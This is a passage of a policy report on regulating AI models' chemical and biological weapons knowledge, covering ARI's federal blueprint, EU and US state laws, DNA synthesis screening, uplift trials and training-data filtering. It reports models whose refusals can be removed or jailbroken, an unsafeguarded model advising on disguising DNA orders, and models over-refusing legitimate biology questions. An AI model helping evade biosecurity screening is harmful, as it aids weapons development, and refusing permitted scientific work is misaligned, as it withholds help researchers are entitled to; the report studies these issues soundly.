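ARI would not let the minimum fall from one cycle to the next. The regulator could relax a technical rule that safety research had made unnecessary, but only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. It could add areas of risk but not remove any of the five, because Congress would have written those into the statute.

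This protects against lobbying, but it works only if someone can measure the margin of safety. Under ARI's plan, Anthropic would have had to convince the regulator that Claude Fable's safeguards were still as robust after it cut the biology blocks. If the regulator couldn't measure the protection well, the easiest decision would be to keep the old blocks, which would continue to hinder biologists. A secret test that counted both dangerous requests answered and legitimate requests refused would make such decisions much easier.

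ARI's blueprint describes how to set a standard but leaves most of the standard's content to the regulator. It contains no minimum block rate for weapons requests, no rule on data filtering and no terms for vetted access. GovAI's recommendations and SecureBio's test prompts are specific enough to adapt into rules, so they would be more useful to a regulator than another general statement of principle.

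### Three phases of examination

One team of federal examiners would test the models, and another would inspect the company's safety practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve keeps supervisors assigned to the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can catch failures that the other misses. Tests may show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while an inspection may show that the developer never ran the tests. A safety incident report or a whistleblower complaint could also prompt an unscheduled examination.

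At first, the government would do all of this work. Private bodies known as independent verification organisations (IVOs) might later take over part of it, if enough competent ones appear:

| Phase | Who checks compliance in each area of risk | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| One | The government | The government |
| Two | The government and one IVO that the developer chooses | The government |
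| Three | One IVO that the developer chooses and one that the government assigns | The government |

The regulator would move an area to the next phase only after certifying that it had enough accredited IVOs. Even in phase three, the government would conduct some of the examinations in every area, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the IVOs' work. ARI designed the plan to work even if no private market develops.

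Chemical and biological weapons would probably be among the last areas to move to private examiners. An examiner would need permission to see classified material, somewhere secure to keep it, and staff who understand weapons production. Few companies could meet these requirements, and each additional company would increase the chance of a leak.

### The 72-hour emergency order

A model might show a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw when the regulator last revised the standards. Under the blueprint, a few senior officials named in the law could then order a developer to stop training a model, stop using it internally, delay its release, add specific safeguards or withdraw it from service.

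The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on an accelerated schedule, but it would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. The developer could appeal.

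ARI says this would be more predictable than current practice. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly holds up releases using unspecified criteria. The deadline would make it harder for an official to keep a model off the market indefinitely for political reasons. A three-day order could still cost a company a great deal if it came just before a launch.

Two difficulties are particular to weapons. The best evidence that a model is dangerous may be the dangerous answer itself, so the court would probably have to examine it in private with help from experts who have security clearance. An order to withdraw a model would also do little once thousands of people had downloaded its weights, so open-weight models have to be examined before release.

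ARI would also give the regulator a less dramatic power that might matter more often. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. The company would bear the burden of delay, which is sensible when the danger is a pandemic, but a slow or understaffed regulator could block a harmless product for months.

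Under ARI's proposal, a company that complied would gain no immunity from lawsuits, and states could still pass stricter laws. Meeting a federal rule would satisfy a state rule on the same conduct only if the federal rule was at least as protective. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so the minimum, which can't be lowered before then, could disappear.

Developers would also have to report to the government every quarter on how much of their research AI systems had taken over, and within four business days of any major change. ARI worries that automated research could speed up progress in every area of risk, including weapons, until models improved faster than the regulator could revise its standards.

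### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already obliges developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including the risk that their models make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

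The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four risks that every signatory must consider. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people, or increases the harm they could do, in designing, acquiring, releasing or using a weapon. Because it includes acquisition, the definition suits chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

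A signatory has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin in case its tests are weak or people bypass its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must not proceed until it has reduced that risk.

The Code lists data filtering first among possible safeguards, but its example is data that might give a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. It doesn't mention weapons data. A signatory may also choose other safeguards from the list instead, such as output filters or limiting access to vetted users.

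The Code may still indirectly push some companies towards filtering, because it requires safeguards to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning well enough for the way the company releases its model. If a developer publishes a capable model's weights, filtering might be the only safeguard it could defend to the Commission, since users can remove most of the others.

Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report must explain how testers drew out the model's abilities, how its scores compare with human ones and what would undermine the company's conclusion. It must include at least five random samples from each relevant test. STREAM found several of these details missing from the public reports of three leading developers. The AI Office can get these details under the Code, although the public may see only a summary.

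At least once a year, the company itself assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The Act lets the Commission challenge the company's conclusions, run its own tests on a model and require changes. ARI's claim that no law requires developers to address the risks adequately is therefore fair about American law but too broad for European law. EU law does require this, but there is so far no common measure of what counts as adequate for weapons risks.

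### What three American states require

California's SB 53 became the template for the other states. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI model could cause such harm by giving someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

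This threshold suits chemical weapons much better than a comparison with COVID-19 does. An attack like Aum Shinrikyo's could count because it seriously injured so many people, even though far fewer than 50 died. The law excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Much of the chemistry of known nerve agents has been in print for decades, so a developer could argue that its model only repeated the literature. That argument would be weaker if the model had adapted a published method to a user's equipment or explained why a particular attempt had failed.

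SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. This is an advance on a voluntary promise, because a company that ignores its framework now breaks the law.

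The company can still change its framework whenever it likes. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, the law would let it loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. The developer would have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model, but nobody would have to agree with them. The law does mention the adequacy of safeguards, but it only requires the developer to describe how it reviews that adequacy.

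New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same content. The New York State Senate's text also requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. New York has added a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that this office can make rules. The office might use that power to demand more detail about chemical and biological tests, but the statute is still mainly about disclosure.

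Illinois's SB 315 uses the same template as the California and New York laws but adds an annual audit by an independent third party (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

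The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids developers from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor does not have to judge whether the thresholds are low enough or the tests good enough, so the developer that tests its model with 50 exam questions about nerve agents could pass every year.

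| Law or proposal | Weapons covered | Main duty | Who judges adequacy | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Assess and mitigate the risk; under the Code, proceed only if it is acceptable | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The same four | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | January 2026 |
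| New York RAISE Act | The same four | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor to check compliance | The developer | January 2028, with disclosure statements from January 2027 |
| ARI's blueprint | The same four and explosives | Meet federal minimum standards | The government | Not yet law |

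None of the states requires a framework to cover data filtering, so a developer that hasn't promised to filter its training data could comply with all three laws without removing anything from it.

### What the developers propose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, so the largest developers no longer dispute that Congress should act. Their reasons may be commercial as well as public-spirited, because a single federal law would be easier to follow than a different one in each state and would bind competitors that spend less on safety.

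ARI contends that none of these proposals would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI promotes a competing plan, so it has an interest in emphasising the contrast. The companies' positions have also kept changing. Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations in November, after ARI had made its criticism. But mandatory testing would not by itself require a model to pass. Any of the three companies could answer ARI by specifying who would set the passing mark for weapons knowledge and what would happen to a model that failed.

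### Slow rules

A regulator that consults widely before each decision will often lag behind the technology. The experts who drafted the EU Code recommended reviewing it about every two years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. A test of virology knowledge that separates safe models from dangerous ones at the start of a two-year cycle could be useless well before the cycle ends.

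ARI's emergency order is meant for imminent threats. An outdated test is a routine problem, so no court would uphold an emergency order to replace it. The law should therefore let the regulator change test questions and scoring between reviews, while keeping the slower procedure for decisions about how much risk is acceptable. The EU drafters suggested a similar combination of regular reviews, continuous guidance from the AI Office and rare emergency updates.

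Developers would still be able to change their safeguards faster than a government could change its standard, but they may use that speed to weaken safeguards as easily as to improve them. A minimum standard also leaves developers free to do more than it requires.

### Thin expertise in government

Judging adequacy takes people who understand both AI models and weapons, and few people do. The EU drafters praised the AI Office's staff but wanted its safety unit expanded to 100 people, and thought it had nobody free to follow frontier AI developments. They cited UK AISI as a better example because it paid technical staff much more than other government bodies did, hired quickly and sent recruiters to California.

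ARI expects a shortage of capacity more than of competence. If the law covered eight developers, one full round of compliance and adequacy checks in five areas of risk would require 80 examinations, not counting incident investigations. The area that includes chemical and biological weapons would also need several kinds of specialist, since a virologist can't judge whether a model has given useful advice about running a chemical reactor.

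ARI's optimism about the government's competence seems justified for weapons, where defence laboratories already employ the specialists, but less so for AI, where companies can pay specialists more than the government can. Its blueprint would give the examiners dedicated funding and special authority over hiring and pay. If Congress imposed the duties without the funding, the result would be worse than an openly voluntary system, because the regulator would have to rely on what companies told it, and a developer could present a lenient examination as official approval.

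### Computing power as a proxy for danger

All these rules decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, which is a crude measure. ARI concedes that better methods may let developers match today's leading models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after three years. A developer could then release an equally dangerous model that falls well below ARI's threshold.

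A lower threshold could cover so many models that examiners would have less time for the few that matter most. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code's drafters assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

Specialised biological models are a larger gap. ESM3, the protein model whose developers removed some viral data, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of the American threshold. The California and Illinois laws would exclude such models of any size, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A minimum standard for weapons knowledge would need a separate rule for specialised models, perhaps based on the kind of data they are trained on.

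For general-purpose models, computing power is easier to defend as a way of deciding which models to test than as a measure of danger. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use but can't know what the model will be able to do. ARI would have the regulator review the computing threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to adopt them. A sensible law would also let the regulator require testing of a smaller model when there was good reason to suspect it is dangerous.

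### The burden on science

ARI's plan would directly burden a few very large companies. It would also burden scientists indirectly, when a model refused a legitimate question because its developer feared failing an examination.

Regulators tend to err on the side of caution. Officials who approve a model that later helps someone make a weapon will face a public inquiry, but nobody will hold them responsible for a vaccine project that took an extra year. A standard that only becomes stricter on dangerous answers would add to the pressure to be cautious, and ARI's blueprint sets no limit on wrongful refusals.

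The EU Code encourages precise methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but it doesn't set a figure that developers must meet. A federal regulator could set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals alongside the minimum rate of blocked dangerous requests, with separate figures for chemistry and biology. A developer would then fail the standard if its model refused too many legitimate requests, such as those from pesticide chemists, or answered too many dangerous ones.

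## The case for controlling materials, and how much models help

A limit on wrongful refusals would make a standard for models less of a burden on science, but some researchers think governments should concentrate on what people can buy and make instead. They argue that much of the information is already public and that an attacker also needs materials and practical skill, so strict limits on models would hold up legitimate research and add little safety.

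### Why information may be the wrong barrier

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the public research and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. The 13 authors worked at universities, research institutes and two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral, which stood to benefit from lighter rules.

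The paper describes an attack as a chain of steps. Someone has to form an idea, turn it into biological data such as a pathogen's genome, turn the data into a living agent, grow and test the agent, and release it. A chatbot helps mainly with information, near the start. The later steps take equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and the paper cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skill and access. Aum Shinrikyo, despite its resources, failed to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin.

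Biological attacks are also very rare, making up about 0.02% of all recorded attacks, according to research cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That may be because the weapons are hard to make, or only because few people want to make them.

Peppin and colleagues found four published studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. In one, small groups of students without scientific training got worrying help from chatbots, but no comparison group attempted the task with only the internet. RAND included that comparison in a study of 45 people, and the plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail to judge the claim.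 Small studies often miss real effects, so these results are weaker evidence against the risk than they seem.

The best argument for controlling materials is that the checks work wherever the attacker's knowledge came from, including a textbook, a colleague or an open-weight model with its refusals removed. That argument doesn't depend on those studies. Governments can also realistically inspect the companies that sell specialised materials, because there are far fewer of them than copies of open-weight models. A supplier's check affects only people who place an order, whereas a cautious chatbot may refuse any student who asks about viruses.

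Help with information can still be dangerous even though an attack requires a chain of steps. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If a model doubles the chance at one step, the overall chance also doubles, to about 0.49%. Any one attacker would still almost certainly fail, but if enough people tried, about twice as many would succeed.

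### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a supplier the genetic sequence they want. The supplier can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop such voluntary safeguards. An attacker can still look for a supplier that doesn't check, much as someone refused by one chatbot can try another.

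In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make these checks mandatory. Scientists, former national security officials and executives of DNA companies also signed. NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a national commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week. Two think tanks organised the letter, and one of them, the Foundation for American Innovation, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.

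The signatories want the rules to cover companies that sell synthetic DNA and manufacturers of the machines that make it. Sellers would check the sequence and the customer before shipping, and keep records of what they sold. An attacker could divide a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces, but with these records investigators could trace the pieces to a buyer even if no single order had looked suspicious.

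The letter calls the evidence on current threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. That helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical paper, could sign the letter alongside the chief executives. Rishi Bommasani, another co-author of the paper, later helped write STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Better tests were one of the paper's main requests, so neither man has clearly changed his mind. The biotechnology commission had itself concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon.

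The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate an industry other than their own, but the DNA companies wanted the rules as well. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, argued that a company able to make DNA should understand what it is making and for whom (Quartz, 2026).

The letter doesn't name a bill, but Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he hoped the letter would help pass the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026. It would have the Secretary of Commerce write the regulations (U.S. Senate, 2026).

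AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the rules would cover every supplier, American or foreign, that sells to American customers. Suppliers would face audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to get dangerous orders past the checks. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from the bill tracker PolicyRisk, adds that the government would keep a list of sequences of concern, and that suppliers would have to support a way to detect split orders while protecting customers' privacy. Fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company. American law does not yet provide a comparable list, outside checks or penalties for weapons knowledge in AI models.

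Congress may choose something weaker. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes a rival bill that would support voluntary standards without creating any regulation. The executive branch has designed a screening system for federally funded science, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend it to everyone else. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists among the obstacles gridlock in Congress, the limits of American jurisdiction, and the risk that the industry will capture its regulator. Hopkins is more hopeful about the effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules even without a treaty.

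### What screening would not stop

Screening wouldn't stop an attacker who already has the organism. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he didn't need to order DNA. Some dangerous bacteria and toxins also occur in nature.

AI also makes screening harder. A protein designed by a model may act like a known toxin even though its gene sequence looks different, so screening that compares sequences may miss it. A model could also advise a customer on how to disguise an order. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off and found that it rarely refused to give such advice. Screening therefore works better if models refuse to help people evade it, so controls on materials can't easily replace limits on models.

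Screening DNA does nothing about nerve agents or industrial poisons. But the argument for controlling materials is strongest in chemistry, because quantity matters more than in biology and many governments already control the main precursors. The argument is weakest for common industrial chemicals such as chlorine. A chemical counterpart to the DNA bill could require sellers of the more worrying unlisted chemicals to verify new customers, keep records and report unusual purchases. The European Union already requires sellers of certain ingredients for explosives to report suspicious transactions.

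### RAND's nine measures

A RAND report from August 2026 treats limits on models and controls on materials as complements. RAND considered how different kinds of attacker would move from an idea to a finished weapon, and chose nine measures that would slow them at different points. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures have four purposes:

- to manage access to dangerous information, including biological datasets and AI tools;
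- to disrupt access to the materials for a weapon;
- to detect signs of misuse early;
- to deter people from trying, partly through public health systems good enough to make an attack less worthwhile.

A mix of defences matters because attackers differ. A lone person with little money may give up when a chatbot refuses or a supplier turns down an order. A state can train its own models and make its own DNA, so deterring it means convincing it that an attack would hurt it too much or achieve too little. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises this reasoning and adds that determined, well-resourced groups can get round controls on both information and materials.

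RAND therefore emphasizes detection. Suppose a chatbot refuses a user's question on Monday, a DNA supplier queries the same person's order on Wednesday, and an equipment dealer gets an odd request on Friday. Each event probably has an innocent explanation, and no company sees all of them. RAND wants a central system for companies to share such signals. This would reduce privacy, since somebody would hold records of what scientists ask and buy, and a biologist whose work matched the pattern might have to explain it to the police. Someone would have to decide who could search the records and how soon to delete them.

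Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, worries most about open biological data and tools from universities, because companies already keep much of theirs private. She told Axios that she wants large new datasets to help cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the parts most open to misuse. Axios notes that such restrictions could slow research. The layered approach spreads that burden over more people, including data curators, suppliers and universities, so it isn't necessarily less burdensome than a strict rule for a handful of AI developers.

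*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also prioritises both kinds of measure. Its recommendations include removing dangerous information from models, enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment, and checking audit logs before anyone synthesises DNA. An audit log could show a supplier how a customer's design was developed, directly linking safeguards on the model to those on the material.

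RAND designed its strategy for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In an October podcast (RAND, 2026), Guerra compared them with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. No plausible chemical attack would kill nearly that many, so we can't use the strategy to decide how to divide effort between models and materials for chemical weapons.

Guerra also told Axios that AI hadn't yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. RAND recommends investing before the danger is undeniable, because new institutions and laws take years to create. That is a good reason to start work on screening, which would be useful whatever models can do. Strict limits on models are harder to justify without knowing how much help the limits would block.

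### How researchers have measured the help

Researchers published larger studies of uplift in 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical laboratory work. The trial's backers included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested work done entirely on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people to write attack plans, including some for chemical weapons.

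| Study | Participants | Task | Models | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence | Leading models of June to August 2025, plus the internet | Internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices: 10 from non-scientific fields, 47 with technical training | Difficult biology questions and coding problems | Several leading models of mid-2025, plus the internet | Internet only |
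| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited training, divided among four kinds of weapon | Written attack plans, graded by experts | One unreleased model | Internet search only |

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They assigned participants to the two groups at random, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Participants tried to produce a harmless virus that biologists use as a research tool, and they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The developers' safety classifiers were off.

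The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

The trial's numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

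Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The trial is good evidence against a gap of more than 20 percentage points, which would have been hard to miss. But the planned rise was slightly more than a doubling, and the trial doesn't rule out a doubling, which lies well inside the interval. The tasks proved so difficult that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

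Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis and ran it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

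The participants' experience supports the sceptics' point about practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping.

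The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project. It also provides little evidence about skilled attackers. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model might help an expert more than it helps a novice.

### Help with work on a computer

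Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Novices answered about 5% of the problems correctly without AI and over 17% with it. The paper calls this "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentages differ by a factor of about three and a half.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these results don't show that AI makes a novice as capable as a virologist. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices hadn't learned to get the most out of them.

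One result supports the sceptics. When the researchers gave both groups the published paper describing the method for a long virology problem, AI brought no advantage. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without them scored 58.2%. On other problems, the models may have helped mainly by finding and explaining the right source, which a determined person could eventually do alone. But this test had its own faults, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models.

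Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. This figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty, and some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Only ten people took most of the tests of biological knowledge, some participants already had experience in testing AI models, and nobody did any laboratory work.

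The two biology studies used models from the same period, so their results probably differ because the tasks were different. Mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers but did much less to help them finish an experiment. Sceptics had predicted this gap. A minimum standard that relied only on question-and-answer tests would therefore overstate the immediate danger from novices.

### A study that includes chemical weapons

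Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights, compared people who used a model to plan from the start with people who had only internet search. Another group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with its help on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Amazon was testing its own unreleased model, but the researchers set their criteria before looking at the results.

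The chemical part of the study had 137 participants, who had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree in these fields. They planned for an attacker with a small budget. The model didn't make their plans technically better by the study's criteria. It improved some operational parts when participants revised an existing plan, but not enough to count as "material uplift". The biological plans showed no material uplift either. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and Amazon says it added safeguards and retested the model before release.

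"No material uplift" is a narrower finding than "no help". An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. A model that helped people only to improve existing plans would fail that test however much it helped. Experts also judged that the model gave expert-level instruction for 69% of the chemical plans it assisted, compared with 19% of the biological ones. Perhaps internet search was already good enough for much of the chemistry, which would fit with how long the science of nerve agents has been in print.

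The participants only wrote plans, so the study can't show whether a model helps someone run a reaction safely or produce a large quantity. Those practical abilities matter most for a chemical weapon. The biological trial can't show this either, because growing cells and making a poison take largely different skills.

### What developers and SecureBio report

Developers also run their own trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift when novices used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger protections. Earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants, so one unusually able person could change the result. Anthropic's finding is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to find little uplift, though a company that markets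 itself on safety also benefits from taking a risk seriously.

More recent reports describe what models can do by themselves. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company said that increasingly autonomous models would speed up medical research but could also help people develop bioweapons without strong safety measures. Because protein design is specialised work, this suggests more risk from capable users than from the novices in the trials.

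SecureBio tracks the trend with its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into one score. The tests range from troubleshooting experiments to writing code that controls laboratory machines. SecureBio reports a clear rise in scores across successive generations of models, though some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their safeguards block risky questions.

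The index measures work done on a computer, and SecureBio accepts that real harm also requires someone to acquire materials and carry out experiments. A reader of its article asked how anyone could show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Nobody can show this yet, and to do so researchers would have to run laboratory trials with several generations of models and check whether success rose with the index.

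### Why mid-2025 models can't settle the question

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Developers had replaced every model in it by late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored well above one of them, OpenAI's o3, on SecureBio's virology questions. Newer models also make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Hong and colleagues mention specialised systems that have greatly reduced errors in analysing DNA sequences, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

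The way people use models has changed as well. Participants in 2025 mostly typed questions into a chatbot, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. An agent that plans an experiment, checks the sequences and examines photographs of the cells might help a novice considerably more, or it might make little difference if the obstacle is a lack of manual skill. The 2025 data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

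The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials as evidence that AI strengthens the work of people with modest scientific backgrounds. The trials support this for written work on a computer, but the largest laboratory trial did not show it for a completed sequence of experiments. Sceptics who cite the same laboratory trial as proof that models are harmless also go further than the evidence allows.

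Under a minimum standard, frontier developers could jointly pay for a continuous trial of how much models help, with new participants and current models every few months. This could produce the next results sooner. Measuring progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did, would give useful results before many participants had finished the whole sequence. The trial should include people with science degrees, since several companies' capability thresholds concern them. It should also include a group that makes a harmless compound requiring practical skills similar to those needed for a chemical weapon.

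## Whether removing data removes the danger

A rule on training data makes sense only if leaving dangerous material out of the data keeps that knowledge out of the model. Researchers test this by training two models from scratch in the same way, one on a full collection of text and the other on a filtered copy. They compare the two models' knowledge, and some also measure how easily someone could add the missing knowledge to the filtered one.

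### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these experiments on text. The team came from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. The final version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

The team used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Its makers had also gathered 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which the team used to build a two-stage filter.

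In the first stage, software searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from the papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a classifier checked the rest, and those it classified as harmless also stayed in. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

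The keyword search flagged 8.4% of the main collection, or about 35 million of its 410 million documents. In a trial on labelled documents, it found 98% of the hazardous ones, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless share would be higher on the open web, where hazardous documents are rarer.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong version removed everything that the keywords flagged. The weak version did the same for most of the training, but added the classifier in a short final phase that contained more scientific text. In that phase, the weak version removed 5.0% of the documents and the strong version removed 9.4%. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

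| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Share of the above-chance score removed | – | 42% | 50% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer judged alone | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Share of the above-chance score removed | – | All | 84% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

A model that guesses among four answers scores 25%, so only the part of a score above 25% is evidence of knowledge. By that measure, the strong filter removed less than half of the model's hazardous knowledge in one format and all of it in the other.

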